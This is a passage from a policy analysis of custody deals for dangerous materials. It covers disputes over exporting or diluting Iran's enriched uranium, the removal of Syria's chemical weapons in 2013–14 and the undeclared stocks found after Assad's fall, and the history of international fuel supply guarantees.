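In June 2025 Russia offered to take the highly enriched uranium and turn it into civilian reactor fuel, and it repeated the offer in February 2026. President Putin said on 1 October that the offer still stood, according to Newsbeast, a Greek news site. In June RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had been mentioned as a possible custodian. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who worked on earlier removals, suggested flying the uranium there, diluting it and keeping it in the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve for countries that lose their supplier. The bank stands on the grounds of the plant that Project Sapphire emptied. Trump has spoken of taking the material to the United States.

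| Destination | What might reassure Iran | What might reassure the United States | Title | Use of the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A friendly government that carried out the 2015 exchange | Russia has no need of Iranian uranium for weapons, and a return shipment would be hard to hide | Passed to Russia in 2015 and would again under a yellowcake trade | Reactor fuel |
| Kazakhstan | Neither an enemy nor a party to the war | IAEA control of the store | Unsettled; the IAEA owns what is in the bank now | Diluted, then held in reserve |
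| United States | Very little | Direct possession | Would presumably pass to the United States | Probably diluted for power reactors, as after Sapphire |

IAEA control is Kazakhstan's main attraction for Washington, but it may now make Tehran less willing to send uranium there. Iran's mission in Vienna said on 18 November that information gathered by inspectors could be used to target Iran's facilities, according to The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), which rejects the claim. Iran wouldn't need to sell its uranium to the fuel bank there, though, because the deposit rule in the IAEA's Statute would let Kazakhstan hold the uranium in diluted form while Iran kept title to it.

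Iranian officials object to any deal that gives the United States the uranium, and Libya's precedent would not change their minds. Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and was later killed. John Bolton, national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Kasraie and Janjevic that Iran's programme could be removed as Libya's was, when American and British officials packed it up and took it to Oak Ridge. In the same interview Bolton, who no longer speaks for the government, said that the only sure way to keep Iran from a nuclear weapons capability was to remove its rulers.

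Iran has also refused to send its uranium to Russia, the custodian it has most reason to trust, so the choice of custodian can't be the main obstacle.

### Five explanations for the refusal

The uranium gives Iran leverage, which it would lose by shipping the stock abroad. This probably explains why Iran wants concessions before it will talk at all, but not why it would dilute the uranium rather than ship it, since dilution also gives up the leverage. In April the Trump administration was reportedly prepared to release about $20 billion of Iranian money in exchange for the stock. The June memorandum went much further, with a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction and an end to all sanctions if the two sides reached a final deal. A government holding out for a better offer might have accepted that, or at least kept export open as a bargaining option, but Iran ruled export out. Iran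 also needed the uranium less for leverage than it did in 2015, because closing the strait had given it a second source.

Iranian officials often cite the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018. In February the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a UN conference that it "dealt a profound blow to trust", and Ferdousipour wanted guarantees against another withdrawal. The complaint is fair, but Iravani still offered, seven years after the withdrawal, to repeat the shipment, so the withdrawal can't by itself explain why Iran's position changed between June 2025 and May 2026.

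The attacks of 2026 fit the timing better. Hafezi and Ayyub's sources said that top officials believed sending the uranium abroad would leave Iran more vulnerable to the United States and Israel, and that the willingness to export half had ended after Trump repeatedly threatened strikes. These sources are anonymous, but in November China, Russia and Iran publicly made a related demand for credible guarantees against further attacks before inspections resume, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *طهران تشترط إدانة الهجمات لاستئناف التفتيش*. One difficulty is that Iravani made his offer four days after the first bombing campaign ended. Iran may still have hoped then that its enemies wanted only the uranium, but that was much harder to believe after the attack of February 2026, the second during negotiations in less than a year.

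Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave Iran further reason for doubt. He said the war would not be over until the uranium had left, Iran had stopped supporting allied militias, and its ballistic missile capability was gone. Giving up the uranium would have met only one of these three demands. The situation closely fits Pauly's assurance dilemma, since one coercer has other demands and a second may strike anyway.

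Iran's leaders could still be wrong about what protects them. Their uranium stockpile did not prevent the attacks of June 2025 or February 2026. The Jewish Press argues that the stockpile was the reason for the strikes and that openness is the surest protection. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to accept because IAEA inspectors were working in Iran and had just measured the stockpile when Israel attacked in June 2025.

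Domestic politics probably made the refusal firmer. Khamenei's order reportedly reflected a consensus within the establishment, and officials call the uranium a national asset. The new leader, whose father and predecessor was killed by American and Israeli bombs, would find it very hard to let the Americans take it. Rival factions also opposed the 2009 swap. But the evidence for 2026 rests mostly on who has spoken and how firmly, and outsiders can't easily tell a domestic constraint from a negotiating position.

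Iran's stated plans for the uranium are the least convincing reason. It says it needs some for medicine and for the Tehran research reactor. Diluted with natural uranium to the 20 percent that the reactor uses, the 60 percent stock would make about 1.36 tonnes. That would last more than two centuries, since the 120 kg in the 2009 swap would have lasted about 20 years. In November Rezaei gave another purpose, nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Kommersant's Russian report *Иран уведомил Россию об отказе вывозить из страны обогащенный уран*. Iran has no such vessels. This use would also worry other governments, because standard IAEA agreements let a state arrange to withdraw naval reactor fuel from inspection. In 2025 Iran was willing to trade all of this uranium for yellowcake.

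### The American case for removal

Richard Nephew, who negotiated with Iran under Presidents Obama and Biden, told the Wall Street Journal, "This stuff has to leave Iran". The stock would be enough for around 11 weapons if Iran enriched it further, which would take weeks with working centrifuges. Iran might also be able to build a bomb without further enrichment. *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment* (Lyman, 2025) calls this a critical point that the debate over the 2025 strikes had overlooked. Iran would have to convert the uranium hexafluoride to metal, and the bomb would be larger and cruder than one made from 90 percent enriched uranium. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*, from the Polish institute PISM, also lists crude devices among the worst cases.

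Vice President JD Vance has asked why a country that doesn't want a bomb needs uranium enriched to 60 percent, and Iran has not given a good answer. He also worries about what Iran could rebuild in five years, under another American president. Sending the uranium abroad would help because Iran would have to start again from raw uranium.

The American position is weak because it requires Iran to act first. An American official told Magdy and colleagues that there would be no sanctions relief unless Iran gave up the stock, and *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War* quotes another saying that Iran "wouldn't get any money unless they performed". In 2015 Iran accepted a gap of 19 days between the shipment and the lifting of sanctions. It would now have to trust Trump, who left the 2015 agreement and declared the next one over after 21 days, though he says that Iran failed to meet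 its commitments.

None of the reported offers of 2025–26 includes a right of return like the one in the Tehran Declaration of 2010, which is the standard remedy for a country that fears being cheated after handing over its material. Such a right could help if the United States failed to lift sanctions, but it would be of little use against bombing, because returning the uranium wouldn't undo an attack and no government would want to fly highly enriched uranium into a war. The United States and Israel would each have to make a believable promise not to attack, and holding Iran's uranium in Russia or Kazakhstan does nothing to make either promise believable.

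### What dilution at home would buy

Dilution appeals to Iran because the uranium stays in the country. How much it would reassure others depends on how far the uranium is diluted. The table applies the earlier model of breakout time to the 6,000 old centrifuges that the 2015 deal left Iran, which do 8 units of enrichment work a month. The weights are for a case in which Iran mixes the whole 60 percent stock with natural uranium or, to get back to the natural level, with enrichment waste containing 0.3 percent U-235.

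| Enrichment after dilution | Weight of the whole stock | Work left for one bomb | Time for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (60 percent) | 0.44 tonnes | 2 units | About a week |
| 20 percent | 1.36 tonnes | 8 units | One month |
| 3.67 percent | 8.8 tonnes | 30 units | Just under 4 months |
| Natural | About 64 tonnes | 100 units | 12.5 months |

People involved in the talks told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had offered to dilute its uranium to no lower than 20 percent. That would delay a first bomb by about three weeks and rule out a crude bomb made directly from 60 percent material, which needs no centrifuges. Diluting to 3.67 percent would delay a first bomb by about three and a half months. It would slow an arsenal more, since ten bombs would take this plant about three years instead of ten weeks. But Iran would then have 8.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, some 43 times what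 the 2015 deal allowed, and would still have to ship most of it out to get back to the old limit.

If Iran diluted its whole stock to the natural level, it would lose as much enrichment work as if it had exported the stock in exchange for yellowcake. The memorandum didn't rule out diluting that far, but there is no sign that Iran has offered it.

Andrea Stricker of the FDD objected that dilution is reversible and "introduces an unnecessary intermediary step" if the aim is to export or destroy the material, as Fortune (2026) reports. She is right that dilution is easier to reverse than export, because uranium in Russia can return only if Russia agrees, whereas Iran could expel the inspectors and re-enrich diluted uranium on its own. It would need centrifuges to do so, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged its known plants. If Iran has no others, dilution and export differ little until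 it rebuilds. But if the undisclosed interior of the Isfahan plant contains a few thousand modern centrifuges, Iran could use them to re-enrich the diluted uranium. American negotiators should therefore care at least as much about getting inspectors into that plant as about whether the uranium is diluted to 20 or 3.67 percent.

Stricker's objection overlooks that dilution, the intermediate step, would also help inspectors account for the uranium. To supervise the work they would have to weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment, so even a first batch would begin to show how much has survived and where it is. Iran could dilute in instalments, each in return for part of the sanctions relief. Each batch would give other governments more time, and Iran could export the diluted uranium later if relations improved.

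No transfer can start without inspectors, and on 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections as long as it refused to condemn the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites.

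## What did the removal of Syria's chemical weapons accomplish, and what did it miss?

Between January and June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, Syria loaded nearly all the chemicals it had declared for its weapons programme onto foreign ships, and other countries destroyed the chemicals. But President Bashar al-Assad's government had hidden part of the programme. Its air force dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017, and the government also attacked towns with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that no removal could have covered. Outsiders began to find the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and they have still not settled 19 of the 26 issues they have raised about Syria's declaration.

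### The threat and the way out

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held belt of suburbs around Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The American government put the death toll at 1,429. UN inspectors, already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, confirmed the sarin but had no mandate to name the attacker. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026), Human Rights Watch and other investigators concluded from the rockets, their trajectories and the scale of the attack that government forces were involved. Assad's government blamed the rebels.

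A year earlier President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line". He now said he had decided on air strikes but would first ask Congress to approve them. Britain's parliament had just voted against taking part, and Congress looked likely to refuse too. On 9 September a reporter asked Kerry, the secretary of state, what Assad could do to avoid a strike. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that he wasn't about to. Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, took up the idea the same day and Syria accepted it. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* attributes Syria's decision to pressure from both Russia and the United States, and to its wish to avoid the strikes.

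Kerry and Lavrov agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September, the day Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria had to list its weapons within a week and disable its production equipment by November, and the whole arsenal was to be eliminated by mid-2014. The American and Russian governments estimated the arsenal at about 1,000 tonnes of agents and ingredients.

On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council turned the framework into a binding schedule. Hours later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The resolution committed the Council to measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria broke its obligations or anyone used chemical weapons there. But imposing them would take a second vote, which Russia, Assad's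 ally, could veto. Syria could therefore cheat with little risk of the forfeit on which Raub's model depends.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, about 1,230 empty munitions, and 41 facilities at 23 sites. The largest item was about 580 tonnes of DF, the main ingredient of its sarin. Syria kept almost no finished nerve agent because its forces mixed the ingredients shortly before an attack, which made the cargo less dangerous to ship. The declaration could still have left out a good deal. Its total exceeded the American and Russian estimate, which may have made it look candid, but that estimate was a guess from outside.

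### Why the weapons could leave, and why nobody needed a rule for their return

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone. Its drafters expected each owner to destroy its own stock at home while inspectors watched, as the United States and Russia did. This is slow, and the United States finished only in 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect. Syria was at war and had no destruction plant, and few other governments trusted it to destroy the weapons itself.

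Resolution 2118 therefore made an exception, authorising any UN member to acquire, transport, transfer and destroy the Syrian weapons that the OPCW's director-general identified. Without it, Denmark would have broken the convention by taking the cargo, and so would every country that later received a container for destruction. The exception applied only to Syria. In 2016 the Council granted another for Libya, and a Danish ship carried Libya's remaining chemical weapons ingredients to Germany.

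Syria's chemical weapons would never be returned, so their removal did not raise the questions that had divided negotiators over the return of Iran's uranium. Syria had no lawful use for nerve agents, and the Chemical Weapons Convention required it to destroy them, so it could hardly claim a right to get them back. No custodian would have to judge whether either side had kept its word, or resist pressure over a return.

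The arrangement also left Syria with no way to get its weapons back if the United States attacked. Syria had protection while the chemicals were still in the country, because the other governments needed Assad's officials and soldiers to bring them out, and a strike would have stopped the work. Russia had also backed the deal. Once the last container had sailed, Assad lost the protection that came from other governments needing his help, but by then the American threat had faded.

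### Getting the chemicals to the coast

The OPCW and the UN ran the operation through a Joint Mission led by the Dutch diplomat Sigrid Kaag. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October 2013. By 31 October, one day before the deadline, they had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites and confirmed that Syria had disabled its production and mixing equipment. Fighting kept them from the other two sites, but Syria said it had moved the equipment from those sites to places they could reach.

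On 15 November the Executive Council set dates for the chemicals themselves. Syria met none of these later deadlines.

| Step | Deadline | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disable production and mixing equipment | 1 November 2013 | 31 October 2013 |
| Ship out the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December 2013 | First load left 7 January 2014 |
| Ship out the remaining chemicals | 5 February 2014, later moved to late April | Last load left 23 June 2014 |
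| Destroy the most dangerous chemicals | 31 March 2014 | 18 August 2014 for those on the *Cape Ray* |
| Destroy everything else | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |
| Destroy the production sites | 15 March 2014 | 2018 |

Syrian soldiers packed the chemicals and drove them in convoys to Latakia, the main port, on roads close to the fighting. Foreign governments supplied containers and vehicles. The Joint Mission checked the loads, but Syria kept possession until the containers were loaded onto two cargo ships, the Danish *Ark Futura* and the Norwegian *Taiko*. Warships from Denmark, Norway, Russia and China escorted the ships.

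By the end of January 2014 only about 4 percent of the chemicals had left Syria. The government blamed the delay on dangerous roads, reported attacks on convoys, and asked for armoured covers for the containers and equipment to jam roadside bombs. American officials answered that Syria already had what it needed and was stalling. About half the chemicals had left by late March, and about 92 percent by late April.

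This acceleration is the best evidence of what caused the delay, and it partly supports both sides. The Joint Mission had the same ships and inspectors in January as in April, so Syria could probably have moved faster. But the Syrian army's capture of Yabroud, a rebel town near the road from Damascus to Homs, made the convoys safer in mid-March. The last 8 percent was at one site near Damascus that the government said it could not reach until June. Syria completed the removal about four and a half months after the February deadline.

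Syria also resisted destroying some of its production sites. It wanted to lock up a dozen hangars and tunnels instead, and the argument over how thoroughly to destroy them lasted into the summer of 2014. Inspectors have since confirmed the destruction of all 27 plants that Syria declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

### Destroying them at sea

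The removal plan had no destination at first. Norway turned down an American request to destroy the chemicals, so the United States asked Albania, which seemed a good candidate because in 2007 it had become the first country to finish destroying its own chemical weapons, with American help. But crowds protested in Tirana, and the prime minister, Edi Rama, refused on 15 November 2013, the same day the Executive Council approved a schedule for destroying the chemicals abroad.

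The United States decided to do the work on a ship, which required no host country. It fitted the *Cape Ray*, an old cargo vessel, with two mobile plants that break down toxic chemicals by mixing them with water and other reagents. The ship left Virginia in late January 2014 and waited in Spain for more than four months because of the delays in Syria. On 2 July the *Ark Futura* transferred its cargo to the *Cape Ray* in the Italian port of Gioia Tauro. The *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes, made up of the DF and some 20 tonnes of mustard agent, in international waters in the Mediterranean. The work took six weeks and ended on 18 August.

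The process left several thousand tonnes of liquid waste, which plants in Finland and Germany treated as they would other industrial waste. Commercial plants in Britain, Finland and the United States destroyed the other chemicals. Syria itself disposed of its isopropanol, an alcohol with many everyday uses. A plant in Texas destroyed the last of the exported chemicals, some hydrogen fluoride, in January 2016.

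Several governments therefore shared custody, each holding the material for a few weeks or months. Most participating countries could accept a short stage, such as escorting ships or burning waste, but none had been willing to host the whole operation. It helped that the cargo, which included the sarin precursor DF, was worthless to these countries, so none wanted to keep it.

### What Syria had kept

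In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check Syria's declaration. Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics, stresses that the organisation certified the destruction only of what Syria had declared. Kerry was less careful in July 2014, when he told an American television programme that the deal had got "100 percent of the chemical weapons out".

Inspectors soon found traces of agents that Syria had not mentioned, and Syria amended its declaration several times. Syria said, for instance, that it had destroyed about 2,000 aerial bombs or converted them to ordinary use, but the inspectors could not confirm this. In 2016 Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, complained about Syria's conduct in a report that Al-Bab calls "blistering". The inspectors eventually listed 26 issues. They have resolved seven, and the OPCW says the other 19 involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria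 may never have declared or that nobody has verified.

The attacks of 2017 showed that the gaps in Syria's declaration were more than record-keeping errors. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked Ltamenah three times in one week that March, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. On 4 April, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Security Council had created to identify the users of chemical weapons, held the Syrian government responsible. Its laboratories reported that the sarin had most likely been made with Syria's stock of the sarin precursor DF, because it contained the same impurities as samples from the declared stock.

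Syria had therefore either held back some DF or made more by the same method. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the OPCW's members treated the attacks themselves as proof that the earlier declaration and destruction had not covered the whole programme.

Leaving some material undeclared does more harm with chemical weapons than with uranium. The 300 kg limit left Iran with too little uranium for even one bomb, but sarin has no such minimum. One percent of what Syria declared would be 13 tonnes, and that much sarin would fill about 200 of the larger rockets used at Ghouta, which held roughly 60 kg each. The 2014 removal could reduce the number and size of the attacks Syria was able to make, but a small hidden stock was enough for further attacks. Other governments would not have had months of warning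 either, and an attack might have been their first sign of the hidden sarin.

Outsiders also find it hard to work out how much material a state is likely to have. Inspectors could not follow Syria's supply chain from the mine onward, as they did with Iran's uranium, because Syria had bought many of its ingredients on the world market as industrial chemicals. They had to rely on Syria's records and its scientists' accounts, and the government controlled both.

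### Chlorine

Chlorine purifies drinking water and goes into plastics and many other products. Syria could not have given it up, and the Geneva framework did not require it to. The convention classifies such chemicals by their intended use, so a cylinder of chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon if someone intends to drop it on a village.

In April 2014 government helicopters began dropping chlorine on villages in northern Syria. The Joint Investigative Mechanism later blamed them for an attack on Talmenes on 21 April, when more than four fifths of the declared chemicals had already left Syria by sea. Assad's government was thus using chlorine as a weapon while handing over its declared chemicals roughly on schedule. Chlorine attacks continued for years. The deadliest, at Douma in April 2018, killed 43 people.

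Custody can't stop chlorine attacks because there is no separate stock to hand over. The cylinders used in attacks are the same as those used in ordinary industry, and a government can replace them within days. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council told Syria to declare its sarin and any chlorine that was "not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". To comply on chlorine, Syria had to report its own intentions. Inspectors can count cylinders, but they learn little from the count about whether the air force plans to use some of them as weapons.

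The removal may also have encouraged the switch to chlorine. Once Assad had surrendered most of his sarin ingredients, chlorine was the easiest way to keep using gas, and it was less likely to bring an American strike because the world regarded it as a lesser weapon. Chlorine is much less lethal than sarin, but it is heavier than air and sinks into the cellars where people shelter from shelling, so it killed them there or drove them into the open. In a 2019 study, the Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war. It attributed about 98 percent to the government and found that around nine in ten had come after Ghouta.

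### A penalty four years later

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons it used at Ltamenah, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the open issues with its earlier declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran were among those against, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria remained a member and kept all its obligations.

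This was the main penalty the organisation itself imposed, and it came four years after the attacks. L'Orient Today describes it as largely symbolic. Assad had by then survived the war's worst years, so losing a vote in The Hague can't have mattered much to him. Resolution 2118 provided for a heavier penalty, measures under Chapter VII, but the Security Council never imposed it. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks. Two months later, after the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base without the Council's approval. In April 2018, after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites.

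### Russia's objections

Russia has disputed the OPCW's findings throughout, partly on grounds of authority. When the organisation's members voted in 2018 to create a team to identify attackers, Russia argued that the convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame and that this power belonged to the Security Council. There is a legal case for this. But the Council had already created a body to identify those responsible, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, and Russia ended it in November 2017 by vetoing its renewal, shortly after the mechanism had blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack.

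Russia also criticises the evidence. The investigators never visited the crater at Khan Shaykhun because of the danger, and they received many of their samples from other people, which is a weakness. However, samples taken there by the Syrian government also contained sarin. On Douma, Russia relies on former OPCW staff who rejected the organisation's account of how chlorine cylinders came to be in two buildings. The OPCW's attribution team examined the alternative explanations and concluded in 2023 that at least one government helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

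Arguments over the OPCW's work continued after Assad's fall. In September 2026 Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council that the OPCW's staff had dragged out the work for more than a decade. The National reports that he said they were looking for "so-called concealed elements" in order to accuse the former government, and that he had "reasonable doubts" about their findings. He also supported resolving the open issues quickly. In a letter to the OPCW, Russia claimed that British experts would enter Syria before the inspectors to destroy evidence of Western involvement in the programme. Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) quotes the letter and treats it as an attempt to confuse the issue.

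By the time Nebenzya spoke, the concealed elements had begun to turn up. The American representative told the same meeting that they included empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, similar to those used in the sarin attacks on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Ghouta in 2013, according to the UN transcript, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). OPCW inspectors took part in the search and confirmed that the weapons were undeclared, which matters because Assad's former enemies now run the country and control the sites. Those who blame rebels for the attacks have to explain why the same types of weapon were in undeclared stores.

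### The search after Assad

When Assad fell, his legal obligations passed to a government that had not built the weapons. The new authorities told the OPCW that they did not "have the knowledge needed" to say what the old declaration had left out, according to Al-Bab. They could give access to any site in the country but did not know which sites mattered. This is probably why the number of open issues has not changed. It was 19 in June 2025, when Syria was already cooperating fully, and still 19 a year later.

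OPCW teams have worked in Syria since March 2025. Besides the 26 declared locations, the organisation has information on more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme, and by May 2026 it had visited more than 20. Samples from rotting buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after someone reported them to the inspectors, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The teams had to leave in March 2026, when the regional war made Syria unsafe, and returned the next month.

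In May they searched several undeclared sites on the northern coast and in central Syria, and found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, said the finds included more than 70 munitions, raw ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it, and that Syria had arrested 18 suspects. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, said the discovery confirmed what his staff had argued since 2014, that the old government had withheld information and tried to mislead them.

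In June Syria expanded its declaration to include another production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, the empty munitions, and two storage sites, at Homs and Al-Qutayfah. In August inspectors watched workers destroy 42 aerial bombs. The bombs were unfilled, as Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out, so the operation removed no sarin, but it was the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified since 2014.

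The bombs never left Syria. In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council had approved faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases, and Adedeji Ebo, a UN disarmament official, told the Security Council that it might be necessary "where conditions require it", according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). The chemicals were shipped abroad in 2014 because of war and distrust. When a government wants the weapons gone, inspectors can have them destroyed inside the country, as the convention intended, provided that the stores are safe from theft and the evidence is preserved for the courts.

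The OPCW's members also had to decide how to restore Syria's voting rights. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back once the director-general reported that it had completed all the measures demanded in 2020. This was the kind of precise release rule Schelling recommends, but it would have punished the new government indefinitely for secrets it didn't know. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Executive Council decide instead, taking account of progress. In July 2026 the Council restored the rights by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances", DW reports, though the 19 issues remained open. The change was reasonable, but it also shows that members can replace even a precise rule when they no longer want to keep it.

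On 24 November 2026 the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told the organisation's annual conference that a team had identified more equipment early that month, probably for producing or using chemical weapons. She also said that Syria had agreed to speed up the work, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), from the state news agency SANA. The only destruction she mentioned was of the 42 bombs. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that on 23 November Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, announced the destruction of a first "chemical missile" and called it a historic turning point. He may have meant either a rocket from the May finds or the August operation itself.

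Syria wants a timetable for finishing the inspections and ending the special measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. Israeli air strikes and a shortage of money, both outside Syria's control, could slow the inspections. Syria's UN ambassador says the strikes have stopped some operations and endangered the teams. Defence24 notes that nobody has independently confirmed how much damage they did, but a strike on an unexamined site can destroy the papers and equipment inspectors need to work out what happened there. The United States said in September that a special fund covered the expected costs of the Syrian missions through 2027, but in October Dallafior warned that members, the United States above all, were paying their dues so late that the OPCW might have to cut its deployments to Syria, according to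 Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

### Was the removal worth it?

The *Cape Ray* neutralised enough DF to make roughly 800 tonnes of sarin, which would have filled some 13,000 rockets of the larger type used at Ghouta. No chemical attack in Syria after 2013 killed nearly as many people as the one at Ghouta. Israel, which had the most to fear from Syria's missiles, stopped issuing gas masks to its citizens in early 2014.

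The timing also mattered, because in the summer of 2014 the Islamic State overran much of eastern Syria and captured several army bases. It later used mustard agent in attacks. If the 1,300 tonnes had still been in the country, some of it might have been in the group's path. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, worries that former officials could sell hidden material to such groups even now, when the amounts are presumably far smaller.

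Critics reply that the deal rescued Assad. Defence24 concludes that it "reduced international pressure but failed to deliver full transparency". For nine months, the governments that had threatened him needed his army to escort the chemicals. He escaped punishment for Ghouta and went on gassing people, and the United States did not strike him for it until 2017. Nanar Hawach of the International Crisis Group told Arab News that a change of government brought the hidden weapons into the open after ten years of "red lines, sanctions and strikes" had failed to do so.

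The critics are right about what followed, but the alternative in September 2013 was weak. Congress might well have refused to authorise the strikes, and Kerry had promised that they would be "unbelievably small". They could have damaged Syria's aircraft and command posts, but American planners did not want to hit the chemical stores and spread their contents over nearby towns, so Assad would have kept nearly all of his 1,300 tonnes. A limited strike might have made him more cautious about using chemical weapons, but he used chlorine at Douma within a year of the 2017 strike. Reports of chemical attacks became rare only after the larger strikes of April 2018, by which time he was also winning the war.

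Giving up the threat of force in exchange for the declared stock was therefore a good bargain. The bigger mistakes came after the last shipment had left Syria. Nothing in the deal stopped other governments from punishing the chlorine attacks of 2014 and 2015, but they mostly chose not to. The Joint Mission closed in September 2014, when the inspectors already doubted the declaration. Governments could have kept it open, and kept the threat of force explicit, until Syria had answered the inspectors' questions. Assad might still have hidden some of his sarin, but he would have had reason to fear the consequences of using it.

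## Can a guaranteed fuel supply replace national enrichment?

Since 2010 the IAEA, Russia and the United States have each set aside uranium for countries that lose their fuel supplier, and Britain has offered a written promise not to interrupt exports. The aim is to let a country run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium itself. No country appears to have used any of these guarantees, and none requires the country it protects to give up enrichment. They are insurance for countries that already intended to buy fuel abroad. Iran, whose enrichment worries other governments most, does not meet the conditions for using them. It has also refused to give up its own plants for a share in a joint one, as Russia proposed in 2005 and the United States in 2025.

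### Reassuring the country that abstains

A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad may reasonably fear that a supplier will cut it off to win an unrelated dispute. Suppliers can ease that fear by putting uranium in a reserve with a release rule they cannot easily override. If the country then forgoes enrichment, its rivals have more assurance than if it had a sealed enrichment plant. President Obama described this bargain in Prague in 2009, when, according to ExchangeMonitor, he called for an international fuel bank and said that access to peaceful nuclear power must be the right of every nation that renounces nuclear weapons.

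Any such guarantee, whether of uranium or of computing power, is worth only as much as the country's confidence that it will work in a crisis. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor without fuel costs its owner $400 million a year, and that a small national enrichment plant costs $40 million a year more than buying fuel abroad. If the chance of a political cut-off is 2 percent a year, relying on foreigners costs an expected $8 million, and the country should buy abroad even without a guarantee. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected loss is $80 million and the national plant looks cheaper. A reserve that would deliver nine times out of ten brings the loss back down to $8 million, but one that would deliver three times out of ten leaves it at $56 million. The guarantee is good enough when

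chance of a cut-off × chance that the reserve also fails × cost of an idle reactor < extra cost of a national plant

A country with enough enemies to fear a fuel cut-off will probably also have trouble satisfying whoever controls the reserve.

An expert group that advised the IAEA in 2005 listed four reasons for wanting a national plant, apart from making weapons: avoiding dependence on foreigners, bad past experience with suppliers, prestige, and the hope of a commercial advantage. A supply guarantee addresses only the first two. It also does not address a government's wish to keep the option of building a bomb.

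### From the Baruch Plan to the 2005 report

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international agency own and control countries' civil nuclear work and materials. No country would have had its own enrichment plant to misuse. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. The plan failed largely over the order of the steps, as later custody deals did.

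President Eisenhower proposed a milder version in 1953, in which governments would contribute uranium and other fissile material to a store run by a new agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The IAEA grew out of his proposal, and its Statute kept part of the idea. Article XII provides for countries under safeguards to deposit any plutonium or similar material they recover beyond their peaceful needs. The agency has never used this clause.

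Article XII came closest to being put into practice after India's nuclear test of 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor. Governments expected many countries to start separating plutonium from used fuel, and from 1978 to 1982 a group of experts tried to turn the article into a system of international plutonium storage. They reached no consensus, and neither did an IAEA committee that discussed guarantees of supply from 1980 to 1987. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) attributes this mainly to disagreement over what commitments should entitle a country to take part. Countries that planned to reuse plutonium also disagreed with those that did not, and feared that suppliers would cut them off. Then reactor building slowed, fewer countries wanted to separate plutonium, and governments lost interest.

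Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, revived the subject in 2003 and appointed the expert group the following year. It suggested five approaches:

- long-term commercial contracts with government backing
- supply guarantees involving the IAEA, possibly including a fuel bank
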